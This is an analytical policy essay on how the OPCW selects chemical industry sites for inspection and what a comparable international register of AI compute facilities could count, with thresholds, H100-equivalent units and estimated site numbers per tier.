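In March 2007 Rogelio Pfirter, then Director-General, criticised the original two-step draw in an interview that the Arms Control Association reprinted. He said it treated a country with seven relevant facilities the same as a country with 1,000. Inspectors therefore visited every facility in the first country and less than 1 per cent of those in the second. He announced that he would change the formula and said most governments were relieved and supportive. He considered this a technical matter and left other issues that were "more political in nature" to the member states.

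The new one-step method applied to inspections from 2008. Pfirter told the Executive Council in September 2007 that it was an interim measure until States Parties agreed on a definitive one. He also wanted more inspections at the OCPFs most relevant to the treaty, and in November 2007 he said the OCPF issue was overdue for resolution.

The 2008 Review Conference noted that directing OCPF inspections towards more relevant facilities was desirable, but it did not decide how. The Council recognised the same need twice in early 2010. It then appointed two ambassadors, Fauziah Mohamad Taib and Pieter de Savornin Lohman, whose advice led to the current method. The Council noted their report in July 2011, and in September the Director-General introduced the method on his own initiative.

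The 2011 method changed which plants inspectors visited within a country, but the OPCW expected each country to receive about as many inspections as before. This probably made the change acceptable, because no government had to take on a larger share of inspections or ask its companies for more data.

### The guidelines on inspection numbers

In October 2011 the Council adopted four guidelines on the number of industry inspections (EC-66/DEC.10). Three concern the share of countries inspected each year, the eight-year limit between inspections in a country, and priority for facilities that inspectors have never visited. The fourth, as quoted in OPCW's *Report on the Results of the Implementation of Policy Guidelines* (2019), keeps the numbers of Schedule 1, 2 and 3 inspections roughly stable.

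If the scheduled tiers stay stable, changes in the total fall on OCPFs. The budget for 2011 paid for 127 OCPF inspections, and by 2015 the figure was 169. When the total later shrank, the OCPFs lost the most:

| Tier | Inspections in 2018 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 42 | 42 | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | 19 | 10 | 10 |
| OCPF | 169 | 137 | 130 |
| Total | 241 | 200 | 200 |

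Between 2018 and 2025, the total number of inspections fell by 41. OCPF inspections fell by 39 and Schedule 3 inspections by nine, while Schedule 2 inspections rose by seven. The Council's guidelines were still in use in 2025, when OPCW's *Report of the 109th Session of the Executive Council* (2025) noted the results of their thirteenth year.

### Listed chemicals or versatile plants

In November 2007 Cuba's ambassador, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, said that verification must "correspond to the hierarchy of risks inherent to the respective category of chemicals". On this view, Schedule 1 and 2 facilities should come first because they handle the most dangerous chemicals. The schedules are also the only risk ranking that all members have accepted, whereas the Secretariat designed the relevance score for OCPFs.

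However, inspection rates already follow this hierarchy. In 2018 inspectors visited 20 per cent of the inspectable Schedule 2 sites and 4 per cent of the OCPFs. OCPFs receive most inspections only because there are so many of them. When the pandemic made inspections hard to arrange, the higher tiers took priority in at least one large country. China agreed a temporary arrangement with the Secretariat in early 2022, and that year it received 14 Schedule 2 inspections, one Schedule 1 inspection and none in the other tiers.

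Pfirter, the United States and several outside experts disagreed, arguing that a versatile OCPF was a more likely source of new weapons than a well-monitored Schedule 2 site. Meier reports that people concerned about the tier considered 10 to 15 per cent of OCPFs especially susceptible to misuse, because their flexible equipment would be easy to convert. A government planning a secret programme would also have a reason to avoid sites that inspectors already visit often.

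A defender of the hierarchy could reply that most OCPF visits are to the 85 to 90 per cent of plants that aren't susceptible. An OCPF visit takes about eight inspector-days, so an unweighted draw would use 53 to 80 inspector-days for each susceptible plant. A Schedule 2 visit takes 18 inspector-days and always reaches a site that handles a listed chemical. But handling a listed chemical doesn't make a site easy to misuse. An ink maker that dilutes thiodiglycol may have no reactor to turn it into mustard agent. The case for shifting inspections to OCPFs therefore depends on how well the Secretariat can identify the versatile ones, and its present score identifies them only moderately well.

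Member states also disagreed about which countries inspections should focus on. Donald Mahley, a senior US State Department official, told the Arms Control Association in February 2008 that he wanted the OPCW to redirect some of its effort towards "unscheduled producers in some of the Third World countries" instead of reinspecting Western facilities where earlier inspections had found no proliferation threat. Some non-aligned countries already suspected that richer states were using a technical debate to portray them as less trustworthy, and Mahley's remark gave them grounds for that suspicion.

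His reasoning is also weak because a plant that was harmless at its last inspection may have installed new equipment since. Suspicion of Washington's motives does not refute the case for inspecting versatile plants. Many of the plants that opened as the industry moved to new regions were OCPFs, so any method based on equipment would have sent more inspectors to the countries where the industry was growing, regardless of those motives.

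Developing countries feared that their share of inspections would rise too far. This had not happened for Asia as a whole by 2021, when the Asian group's share of planned inspections was well below its share of sites. The group includes Japan, so its figures do not show whether the same was true of poorer countries alone.

### What a fair share would be

Pfirter objected that the original draw was unfair to countries with few plants. China, which has more declared facilities than any other country, also asks for fairness. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023) calls for geographical balance in inspections and opposes any additional burden on industry.

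China declared 1,390 inspectable sites for 2022, about 28 per cent of the world total. By April 2023 it had received 475 industry inspections, more than any other country but only about a tenth of all those carried out. China can therefore cite its inspection total, while a country with one plant can argue that its plant is much more likely to be inspected than a Chinese one.

The treaty's cap of 20 Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections per country a year protects China most. There are only about 260 inspectable Schedule 1 and 2 sites worldwide, so more than 1,100 of China's sites must be in the two capped tiers. Balancing inspections between countries is a reasonable way to share the burden, but it is harder to defend as a way of finding misuse, because the cap does not depend on what the plants could make.

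By the end of 2018, eight very small States Parties had gone about eight years without an industry inspection, up from three in 2014. They had only one or two inspectable OCPFs each, and two of them had declared none for some time. OPCW concluded that the Secretariat was unlikely ever to meet the eight-year guideline.

The guideline on coverage was easier to meet. OPCW reported that 54 per cent of countries with inspectable facilities received an inspection in 2013. The share rose to 63 per cent in 2014, which OPCW attributed mainly to OCPF inspections reaching more countries. It was 61 per cent in 2017 and 54 per cent again in 2018. A random draw can reach half the countries every year and still miss the same small country for a decade. A fixed rotation for countries with one or two plants would prevent such gaps, but their governments would then know roughly when to expect inspectors.

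### Naming another country's plants

The OPCW says the 2011 method is interim because it leaves out proposals from member states, but it does not name the governments that withheld agreement. Each side's arguments follow from how such proposals would work.

Governments sometimes learn things from satellite images or intelligence that a plant's declaration does not show. A government with doubts about a plant can request a challenge inspection, but this amounts to an accusation. The United States has been reluctant to request one because it feared the political repercussions if inspectors found nothing, as Mahley explained in 2008. Proposing a plant for inspection would only raise its odds of a routine visit, so neither government would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing.

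The main objection is that governments could use proposals to pursue political or commercial rivalries, by repeatedly naming the plants of an adversary or of a company that competes with one of their own. Proposals would also weaken the Secretariat's defence that it selects plants at random and singles nobody out. The American accusations in 2003 suggest that the fear of political use was reasonable.

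Limits on proposals could meet much of this objection. The treaty's yearly limits on inspections of any one site and any one country would still apply. Proposals could carry a small weight and remain secret, so the host could not tell a proposed plant from one drawn by chance. They would also need a quota, because if each of the 193 States Parties named five plants, the list could contain 965, more than seven years' worth of OCPF inspections at the 2025 rate. Regional groups could draw up shorter lists, but a country might then have to persuade its neighbours before naming a plant.

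Even with these limits, the benefit would be modest. The draw includes only declared plants, so a proposal could not lead to an inspection of a suspicious site that its government had left off the register. Jonathan Tucker, in the same Arms Control Association collection, suggests using challenge inspections at first to resolve ambiguities, such as whether a facility should have been declared. This would address undeclared sites, which are the more serious gap, but governments would have to stop treating every challenge inspection as an accusation.

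### Why an interim method has lasted since 2012

A definitive method has to address state proposals, because the treaty includes them. The Secretariat can improve the formula, but it can't remove the interim label on its own. In February 2021, the method's ninth year of use, the OPCW still called it interim (OPCW, 2021).

The existing method also needed less agreement than any replacement would. The Director-General introduced it after consultations, and the Council only had to note the ambassadors' report. A definitive method would require governments to agree on the weight given to geography and relevance and on the use of proposals, and a change in any of these would give some countries more inspections. Governments that disagree about all three can accept an interim method because doing so does not commit them to its principles.

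For several years the Secretariat had its own reason to leave the method alone, since it was meeting three of the four guidelines and hoped to meet the fourth, the eight-year limit. In its report on 2016, OPCW asked to keep the method and the number of inspections unchanged for longer before deciding whether to correct anything. Two years later it had concluded that the limit would probably remain unmet. By 2020 OPCW was recommending improvements to the method, but States Parties had still not agreed on a permanent method.

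### When most countries run out of new sites

Giving priority to never-inspected facilities suited the early years, when inspectors had seen few OCPFs. By the draw for 2018, they had still not visited 2,481 of the 4,126 inspectable OCPFs. These sites were very unevenly spread among countries. In the 2019 pools, more than half of the 79 countries had no uninspected site left in pool A, while four had between 60 and 299 each.

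In its report, China asks the OPCW's Industry Cluster, the forum for consultations on industry matters, to discuss the "tipping point" of OCPF inspections. China does not define the term, which probably means the stage at which most countries have no uninspected sites left. At that stage the guidelines conflict. Giving priority to new sites would concentrate inspections in four or five countries, while the guidelines on coverage and the eight-year limit call for return visits elsewhere.

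Countries with no new sites depend on return visits for inspections. The Secretariat made 14 return visits in 2012, and OPCW simulations suggested that at this rate some countries could wait about 15 years between inspections. In 2013 the Secretariat proposed raising return visits to 20 per cent of OCPF inspections, together with a larger budget. Return visits rose for some years, but the number planned for 2022 was again close to 14. More countries now depend on return visits than in 2012, so long gaps between inspections may become more common unless the number of return visits rises again.

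States Parties have three main options. They could let inspections concentrate in the few countries with new sites, but the national cap limits how far this can go. They could raise the cap, but that would require changing the treaty, and the countries with the largest industries would have the most reason to object. Or the Director-General could reserve more inspections for return visits. This would spread inspections widely, but inspectors would revisit plants in small countries while hundreds in the largest countries had never been inspected. This third option is the most likely outcome because the Director-General can already do it each year without a new agreement.

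### From 241 inspections to 200 and back

Governments have found it easier to agree on how many inspections to hold than on where to hold them. India's ambassador to the OPCW said in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Kumar Tuhin* (2025) that the Conference decided in 2023 to restore the pre-pandemic total of 241 inspections a year. He welcomed a Council decision to hold 210 in 2026 and 241 in 2027.

In its separate budget statement, *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027*, India insists that 241 inspections would be a restoration, not an increase. It also suggests covering any shortfall in 2027 with money left over from 2024. The request affects India too, since its National Authority recorded 22 inspections in the country in 2023. The United Kingdom also supports the return to 241, according to its *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026).

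The Secretariat may not be able to carry out this many. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (March 2026) warns that even the 210 planned for 2026 may not be feasible. It cites worsening security, rising travel costs and restrictions on operations in several countries. Late payments by member states also forced the OPCW to take €3 million from its reserve fund in 2025. Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents* lists a decision on the draft 2027 budget that the Council adopted in October 2026.

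The 200 inspections in 2025 took place in 39 countries. If about 80 countries still had inspectable facilities, this was just under the 50 per cent that the guidelines require. The planned increase in inspections would help cover more countries, especially if most of the additional visits were to OCPFs, the only tier with facilities in every declaring country.

States Parties are also discussing how the Secretariat assesses risk at Schedule 2 sites and how often inspectors should return to them. This affects OCPFs because all tiers share the same inspectors. In 2018 the Secretariat visited all 13 Schedule 2 sites that it had never inspected and returned to 29 of the other 196, or about one in seven. A third fewer return visits would save about 175 inspector-days, enough for roughly 22 OCPF visits.

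India opposes any change to the Schedule 2 method without consensus among States Parties. Tuhin adds that any change must respect Article XI, which protects members' economic and technological development. A consensus rule would prevent officials from reclassifying a country's factories as high-risk without its consent, but it would also let a single government block a correction that inspectors considered technically necessary. The OPCW does not always require consensus. According to China's report, it adopted decisions on Syria even though China and others voted against them. The Director-General also revised the OCPF method in 2007 and 2011 after consultations but without a definitive agreement among governments. If India's condition had applied to those changes, the Secretariat might still be using the original two-step draw.

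## Choosing what a compute register should count

The Convention bases its thresholds on a ranking of chemicals by hazard. A register of AI compute facilities has no such ranking, because one H100 is as dangerous as another, so its designers need a unit that reflects risk in some other way.

### Why chips have no schedules

The treaty's ban depends on purpose, but its drafters could use the substance as a rough guide to purpose, since almost nobody needs sarin for peaceful reasons. The type of chip is no such guide, since a bank, a weather service and a company training the world's most capable AI model may all buy H100s. The risk depends on how many chips work together and what their operator runs on them.

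A data centre can also change use much faster than a chemical plant, because the operator only has to load different software. A prohibited training run leaves no residue for inspectors to sample, and most of the evidence is in logs that the operator keeps.

Some proposals borrow from the chemical treaty without resolving this difference. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites the OPCW's schedules and inspections as a model. It proposes monitoring built into chips, usage logs from cloud providers, audits of major data centres and challenge inspections of facilities suspected of exceeding a threshold. These measures all check quantity or use, and none ranks hardware by hazard. The paper also claims that the chemical system makes covert weapons programmes difficult to maintain undetected, but this is too strong given that the OPCW could never verify Syria's declaration.

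*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports the view that the treaty's precursor controls are a strong analogy for compute governance, but cautions that all such analogies have significant limitations. Like the precursor thiodiglycol, a chip is an ingredient with many lawful uses. But the finished products differ. Ten tonnes of a precursor can yield only a limited amount of mustard agent, while a trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone with access can copy.

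A register could therefore include two kinds of declaration, one about who owns large clusters and one about how the owners use them, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes. Ownership is less sensitive than use. For declarations of use, the paper calls for technology that would let an operator prove compliance without revealing secrets such as model weights.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes two ways to record use. In a low-detail registry, the data centre notes whether each job was training or inference (running a finished model), its size, and the model and project it was for. An operator could probably falsify these entries, because nobody re-runs the work to check them. The second is a full training transcript, with the data, settings and intermediate versions needed to repeat the run. This would be harder to fake but would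 contain much of what a company most wants to protect. A first register would do better to start with ownership and capacity and add only a few simple questions about use.

### Five possible units

| Unit | What it measures | How inspectors could check it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Hardware on the site | Count the chips and read their serial numbers | Differences between chip models |
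| FLOP/s | Peak speed of the hardware | Multiply the count by each model's known speed | What the chips are doing |
| Network bandwidth | Whether chips can share one large job | Examine cables, switches and settings | Work that needs little communication between chips |
| Electrical power | Overall size of the facility | Read the meter and inspect the cooling equipment | Whether the computers are AI chips |
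| FLOP per training run | Size of one job | Examine logs or repeat part of the run | Inference and idle capacity |

Sastry and colleagues' *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists detectability and quantifiability among the properties that make compute feasible to govern. The five units differ widely in how detectable and quantifiable they are.

Chips are the easiest to count. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests giving each AI-capable chip a unique identifier, which inspectors could compare with the declaration. American export rules may move in this direction. According to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*, a House committee passed a bill in 2026 that would require location tracking for exported advanced chips. But a plain count treats a 2020 chip and a 2026 chip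 as equal.

FLOP/s corrects for this, but it needs a rule about number formats. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. A cluster of 60,000 H100s is therefore below a threshold of 10^20 operations per second if the register counts 16-bit operations, but above it if the register counts 8-bit operations. Manufacturers also advertise a higher "sparse" speed, which assumes that the chip can skip some of the calculations.

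One solution is to multiply speed by the length of the numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* does this with a metric called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

The factor of 2 reflects the two operations in each multiply-accumulate step, a multiplication and an addition. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. At 8 bits the speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the TPP is almost the same. Dividing any chip's TPP by 15,824 converts it into H100-equivalents.

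Power is a coarser measure, but an operator would find it hard to hide. Running 1,000 H100s takes roughly 1 megawatt, so a site that declares 5,000 should draw about 5 megawatts. If its grid connection is supplying 40 megawatts, the government needs to explain the difference. Ordinary servers and cryptocurrency mining also use a lot of electricity, so a high reading doesn't prove that a site has undeclared AI chips.

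FLOP per training run comes closest to measuring the activity of concern, but it describes a training job rather than a facility, and the developer may not own the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses a comparison between cloud providers and banks, since both are intermediaries for regulated activity. A cloud provider could report its customers' large jobs, but a company that trains on its own chips has no intermediary to report on it.

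A threshold in FLOP can still be translated into a size of cluster. The number of chips needed is

N = C ÷ (p × u × t)

where C is the total FLOP, p is the peak speed of one chip, u is the share of that peak in actual use, and t is the time in seconds. The next table assumes H100s at 16-bit precision and 40 per cent of peak.

| Size of training run | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | Time on 100,000 H100s |
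|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 3 | 4 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP | 32 | 42 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 29 days |

FLOP/s, expressed in H100-equivalents, looks like the best choice for the main threshold. An inspector can check it on an idle cluster, and it stays meaningful when operators mix different chips. Power could serve as a cross-check, much as importers' reports provide a check on exporters' reports under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

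### What governments have counted so far

An American executive order of October 2023 was the closest any government has come to a compute register. It directed the Commerce Department to make companies report the existence, location and total computing power of their large clusters. A cluster counted as large if its machines were in one data centre, were connected at over 100 gigabits per second, and could together perform at least 10^20 operations per second, which is about the capacity of 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision.

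The department's draft rule (Federal Register, 2024) kept the speed threshold but raised the network threshold to 300 Gbit/s (Mayer Brown, 2024). It also dropped the condition that the machines be in one data centre. Instead, it grouped machines that were "transitively connected", so if A links to B and B links to C, all three count as one cluster. This would have stopped a company from dividing a cluster on paper while leaving the cables in place.

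The Bureau of Industry and Security, which also collects American chemical declarations, was responsible. Companies would have reported every quarter and included their plans for the next six months, whereas an OCPF declaration is annual and covers only the past. A company that no longer met the thresholds would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the survey would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year.

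The rule also required reports on training runs of more than 10^26 operations. As the table above shows, 32,000 H100s can finish such a run in 90 days, although a cluster of that size is only a third of the hardware reporting threshold. The developer would have had to report the run, even though the cluster's owner had no duty to report the hardware. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the department does not appear to have issued a final rule.

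Most other rules that use compute thresholds apply to models and their developers. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as an indication that a model is general-purpose, and the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. California's frontier AI law applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and New York's RAISE Act also places its duties on developers. None of these laws creates a list of clusters. The American AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, a set of export controls, also used a 10^26 threshold, but the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq.

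Rules for data centre sites mostly concern electricity. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power demand to report their energy use each year. In the United States, Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) analyses a Senate bill that would make data centres of 20 megawatts or more pay the full cost of supplying them with electricity. The bill adds together sites under common ownership and counts a project built in phases at its expected final size. It passed the Senate 62 to 33, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs*, and still needs House approval.

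Another bill would require yearly environmental reports from any AI data centre, or connected group of them, above 50 megawatts. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes this bill and a third, on grid costs, which has a 100-megawatt threshold. The House passed the third bill by 417 votes to 3, but Senate Democrats blocked it.

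| Rule or bill | Threshold for a facility | Rough equivalent in H100s | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order and draft rule | 10^20 operations per second | 100,000 | Order revoked in 2025 |
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | 500 kilowatts | 500 | In force |
| Senate bill on grid costs | 20 megawatts | 20,000 | Passed by the Senate only |
| AI Environmental Impacts Act | 50 megawatts | 50,000 | Not enacted |
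| House bill on grid costs | 100 megawatts | 100,000 | Passed by the House only |

The highest thresholds are 200 times the lowest because their drafters wanted to know different things. A 500-kilowatt data centre matters to an energy statistician but would be of little interest to an official tracking the largest AI models. The energy rules could still help a compute register because, where they apply, operators must measure their sites and governments must decide which buildings count as one site.

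### A treaty threshold of 16 chips

Treaty proposals use much lower thresholds because they are meant to stop some AI development. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed banning the development of AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, developed this idea in much more detail in a draft agreement on superintelligence. No government has adopted the draft, but MIRI still promotes it and published a short version, *Summary*, in May 2026.

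The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. It also covers any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, a threshold more than 6,000 times lower than the American one. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers exceed 25 Gbit/s in total, or if they work together on a job. Two standard servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit, so a third in the same building would create a covered cluster.

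A group of chips is also covered if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in sixteen H100s, even if its speed is below the limit. The H200, a later Nvidia chip, is as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so ten of them would exceed the memory limit. MIRI added this test to make it harder to spread an illegal run over many small groups of chips.

The limit of 16 follows partly from the limits on training. At 8-bit precision and half of peak speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could therefore carry out a run that needed approval, but would find a banned one impractical. The limit also takes cost into account. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so very few hobbyists would own a covered cluster.

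On the same assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 16 H100s about 200 years, so the limit is far stricter than needed to find companies that train the largest models. MIRI chose it to allow for improvements in algorithms and because it wants to ban runs smaller than some that companies already carry out. A register without a ban would not need a limit nearly as low.

A low threshold also covers sites that may be hard to detect. MIRI thinks that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. It is unsure about 1,000, and expects that sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. For sites too small for other countries to find, a register depends on each government's honesty and its ability to police its own companies. MIRI mentions the option of starting with the largest sites and lowering the threshold in stages, but warns that this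 would give states more time to hide chips.

### The case against compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the limitations of compute thresholds as a governance strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She concluded that the thresholds governments had adopted were likely to fail. MIRI itself cites an estimate that supports part of her argument: the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year.

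Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends thresholds as one tool among many. Regulators could use compute to decide which models to examine more closely, then apply other measures, such as capability tests or the number of users. The paper also considers "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms, highly promising. MIRI would prefer to limit training according to the capabilities of the finished system, but nobody can reliably predict these before training. Predicting them for a facility register is even harder, because the facility's owner may not know which models customers will train there.

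A first filter is of little use if it selects too many cases. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10^26. Governments declared far more OCPFs in 2024 (4,617), and the Secretariat copes with those because a declaration is short. The projected model counts would be a more serious problem for a regulator that has to study every model in depth than for a register that only records where facilities are.

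Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) raises a different problem. Developers can make a model more capable by giving it more compute each time it answers a question, so a model trained below a threshold might match one trained above it. An older model may be unable to make good use of 100,000 times more compute, though. Including inference in the threshold would make it much harder for regulators to apply, because it would then depend on how people used the model as well as on the model itself.

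His argument is a reason to prefer capacity as the unit for a register, because a threshold in FLOP/s covers a cluster whether it is training a model or running one. But his argument also weakens the case for a network test. Thousands of copies of a model can answer different questions without fast links between them, so an operator could spread them over many small sites. To count the total, regulators would have to add up each owner's sites, as the Senate bill does for electricity.

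### Looking for a marker like phosphorus

A compute register needs a question as simple as the treaty's PSF test to separate the more worrying clusters from others of the same size.

Fast networking is the obvious candidate because training a large model requires chips to exchange results constantly, and an operator can read the speed of its links from a purchase order. But the speeds in the American documents no longer separate one large AI cluster from another. Nvidia's standard server with eight H100s has network ports of 400 Gbit/s each, so a single port exceeds the draft rule's threshold of 300 Gbit/s. That threshold would cover nearly every large AI cluster, just as a test for chlorine would cover nearly every chemical plant.

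It would be better to ask operators how many chips they have connected at full speed in one network. A site with 50,000 H100s in a single network can run a much larger training job than a site with 50 separate networks of 1,000, although both have the same total FLOP/s. Operators could get the number from their network plans, and inspectors could check it against the cables. An operator could rewire the site after the inspectors left, so each answer would need a date, and operators would have to report changes.

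The 2023 order's rules for models came closer to using a hazard class. They set the reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general figure. The threshold was lower because the subject was more dangerous, as in the Convention's schedules. A facility register could not easily copy this, because a data centre that rents out its chips may not know what data its customers use.

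For each registered site, governments could declare whether anyone has used it in the past year to train a model above an existing legal threshold, such as the EU's 10^25 FLOP. Developers covered by the AI Act already have to work out whether their models exceed that threshold, so they could tell the data centre. The declaration would miss a developer who was hiding a project, so the register should not rely on it alone. But a government that answered falsely would be making a definite statement that others could later disprove.

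### Which computers to leave out

The treaty exempts sites that make only hydrocarbons or only explosives. The equivalent for compute would be to exempt hardware that can't do AI work at a useful speed, such as the single-purpose chips in many cryptocurrency mines. Phones, games consoles and office computers need no exemption, since few people own enough of them in one place to reach any of the thresholds above.

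Exemptions based on current use would be much riskier, because an operator can change the use quickly. MIRI's draft addresses this by applying its exceptions to activities. An international body could allow larger training runs for purposes such as self-driving vehicles or medical technology, but the chips would stay on the register.

The Senate's electricity bill excludes computers that are ancillary to a facility with another main purpose. This makes sense in a bill about electricity prices, but in a compute register it could leave a large cluster unregistered. A car manufacturer with 20,000 H100s beside its assembly line might argue that the chips were ancillary to making cars.

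A compute register should also avoid the mistake in the treaty's hydrocarbon rule, which exempts whole sites rather than the hydrocarbons themselves. If the register exempted cryptocurrency mines as sites, a mine that installed a few AI chips would either keep an exemption it should have lost or have to declare thousands of irrelevant machines. Exempting mining chips, wherever they are, would leave only the AI chips to count.

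## Drawing compute tiers and estimating their load

A register that measures sites in H100-equivalents still needs thresholds and a duty that applies at each one. The four tiers below are an invented example, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. No government or organisation has proposed them.

| Tier | Site | Register | Report use | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 H100-equivalents or more | Yes | Every quarter | Every year |
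| 2 | 10,000 to 100,000 | Yes | Every year | By weighted draw |
| 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 | Yes | No | No |
| Catch-all | Under 10,000, but with 10 megawatts or more of IT power | Yes, with types of equipment | No | By weighted draw, from 100 megawatts |

The declaration threshold is 1,000 H100-equivalents and the inspection threshold is 10,000, the same tenfold ratio as in Schedule 2. Tier 1 is stricter than the Convention is in practice, because inspectors don't visit every facility each year, even under Schedule 1.

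To report how each site is used, a government would state how many chips the site's largest single network connects, whether anyone has trained a model there with more than 10^25 FLOP since the last report, and which customers rent a large share of the chips.

The catch-all tier covers sites that could hold a large cluster but declare few or no AI chips. An IT power of 100 megawatts, which is the electricity available to the computers, excluding cooling, is enough for about 68,000 H100s, or for more than 100,000 H100-equivalents of the newest chips. Inspectors would visit to check that the racks hold what the declaration lists. A site that fits both Tier 3 and the catch-all tier has the duties of both, so that a 100-megawatt site can't avoid inspection by declaring 1,000 AI chips.

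### From capacity to training time

The next table converts each threshold into training time, assuming 16-bit precision and 40 per cent of peak speed.

| H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 × 10^23 | 50 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 289 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 3 days | 29 days |
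| 1,475,000 | 1.9 × 10^28 | 5 hours | 2 days |

The last row is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI ranked in late 2026 as the largest AI data centre by computing capacity.

A site just below the Tier 3 threshold would need more than nine months to reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A site just below the Tier 2 threshold would also need more than nine months to reach 10^26 FLOP, the level in California's law. The lowest tier threshold would have to be about 800 to rule out a 10^25 FLOP run within a full year.

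The times depend too heavily on the assumptions to justify that much exactness. At 8-bit precision and half of peak speed, 1,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in 116 days instead of 289.

The table can also help determine how often sites should report. A Tier 1 site can finish a 10^26 run in a month, so it could complete a dozen before a yearly report and three before a quarterly one.

### How many sites each threshold would catch

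Nobody has a complete list of AI data centres, but Epoch AI's public database is probably the best substitute. Epoch AI estimates each site's capacity from satellite images, permits and company statements. In a table it published in June 2026, 24 operating sites had at least 100,000 H100-equivalents and 39 had at least 10,000. These counts use a later, lower estimate for one Chinese site.

On this list, lowering the threshold tenfold adds 15 sites, an increase of about 60 per cent. The extra sites hold only 12 per cent of the listed capacity (0.9 million of 7.6 million H100-equivalents).

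The real increase in the number of sites must be much larger, because the list is weighted towards big ones. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a site normally qualifies if it is due to reach about 100 megawatts, though the threshold is lower outside the United States. Smaller sites are harder to find and together may use a lot of power. The smallest site in a copy of the data that Globaia (2026) made in September had 11,470 H100-equivalents, so the database can't be used to estimate Tier 3.

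*Built for Purpose* (Sieker, 2025) reports that the EU is setting up 19 "AI Factories" with up to 25,000 H100-equivalents each and plans five clusters about four times as large. If all of them reached full size, five would meet a threshold of 100,000 and 24 would meet a threshold of 10,000, nearly five times as many. A government programme isn't a fair sample of the market, but this list at least includes the smaller sites. The EU's energy reporting rule can't provide a fair sample either, because it selects data centres by electricity rather than by AI chips.

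The world's total stock of chips limits how many sites could fall in each tier. In September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the database's coverage at 44 per cent of global AI compute, across 86 sites. Globaia's copy of the database lists a total of 13.9 million H100-equivalents at those sites, which implies a world total of about 32 million. That is roughly double the figure in The Decoder's January report, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A stock of 32 million would allow at most 320 sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents each, or 3,200 sites with 10,000 each.

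A more realistic estimate requires guesses about size. Suppose 60 sites worldwide have at least 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's June list had 24 such sites, but even the larger September list covered less than half of the world's compute. Suppose also that these sites average 280,000 H100-equivalents, the average on the June list, while Tier 2 sites average 30,000 and Tier 3 sites average 3,000. The next table compares two rates at which the number of sites might grow as the threshold falls.

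| | Five times as many sites for each tenfold cut | Ten times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Sites with at least 100,000 | 60 | 60 |
| Sites with at least 10,000 | 300 | 600 |
| Sites with at least 1,000 | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| H100-equivalents needed | 28 million | 49 million |

The second column would require far more chips than the world has. The first fits within the world's supply, with about 4 million chips left over for smaller sites. Using the first column, the register would have about 60 sites in Tier 1, 240 in Tier 2 and 1,200 in Tier 3. Each number could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If the same pattern continued down to MIRI's threshold of 16, the register would have about 27,000 sites, five times as many as the OPCW's.

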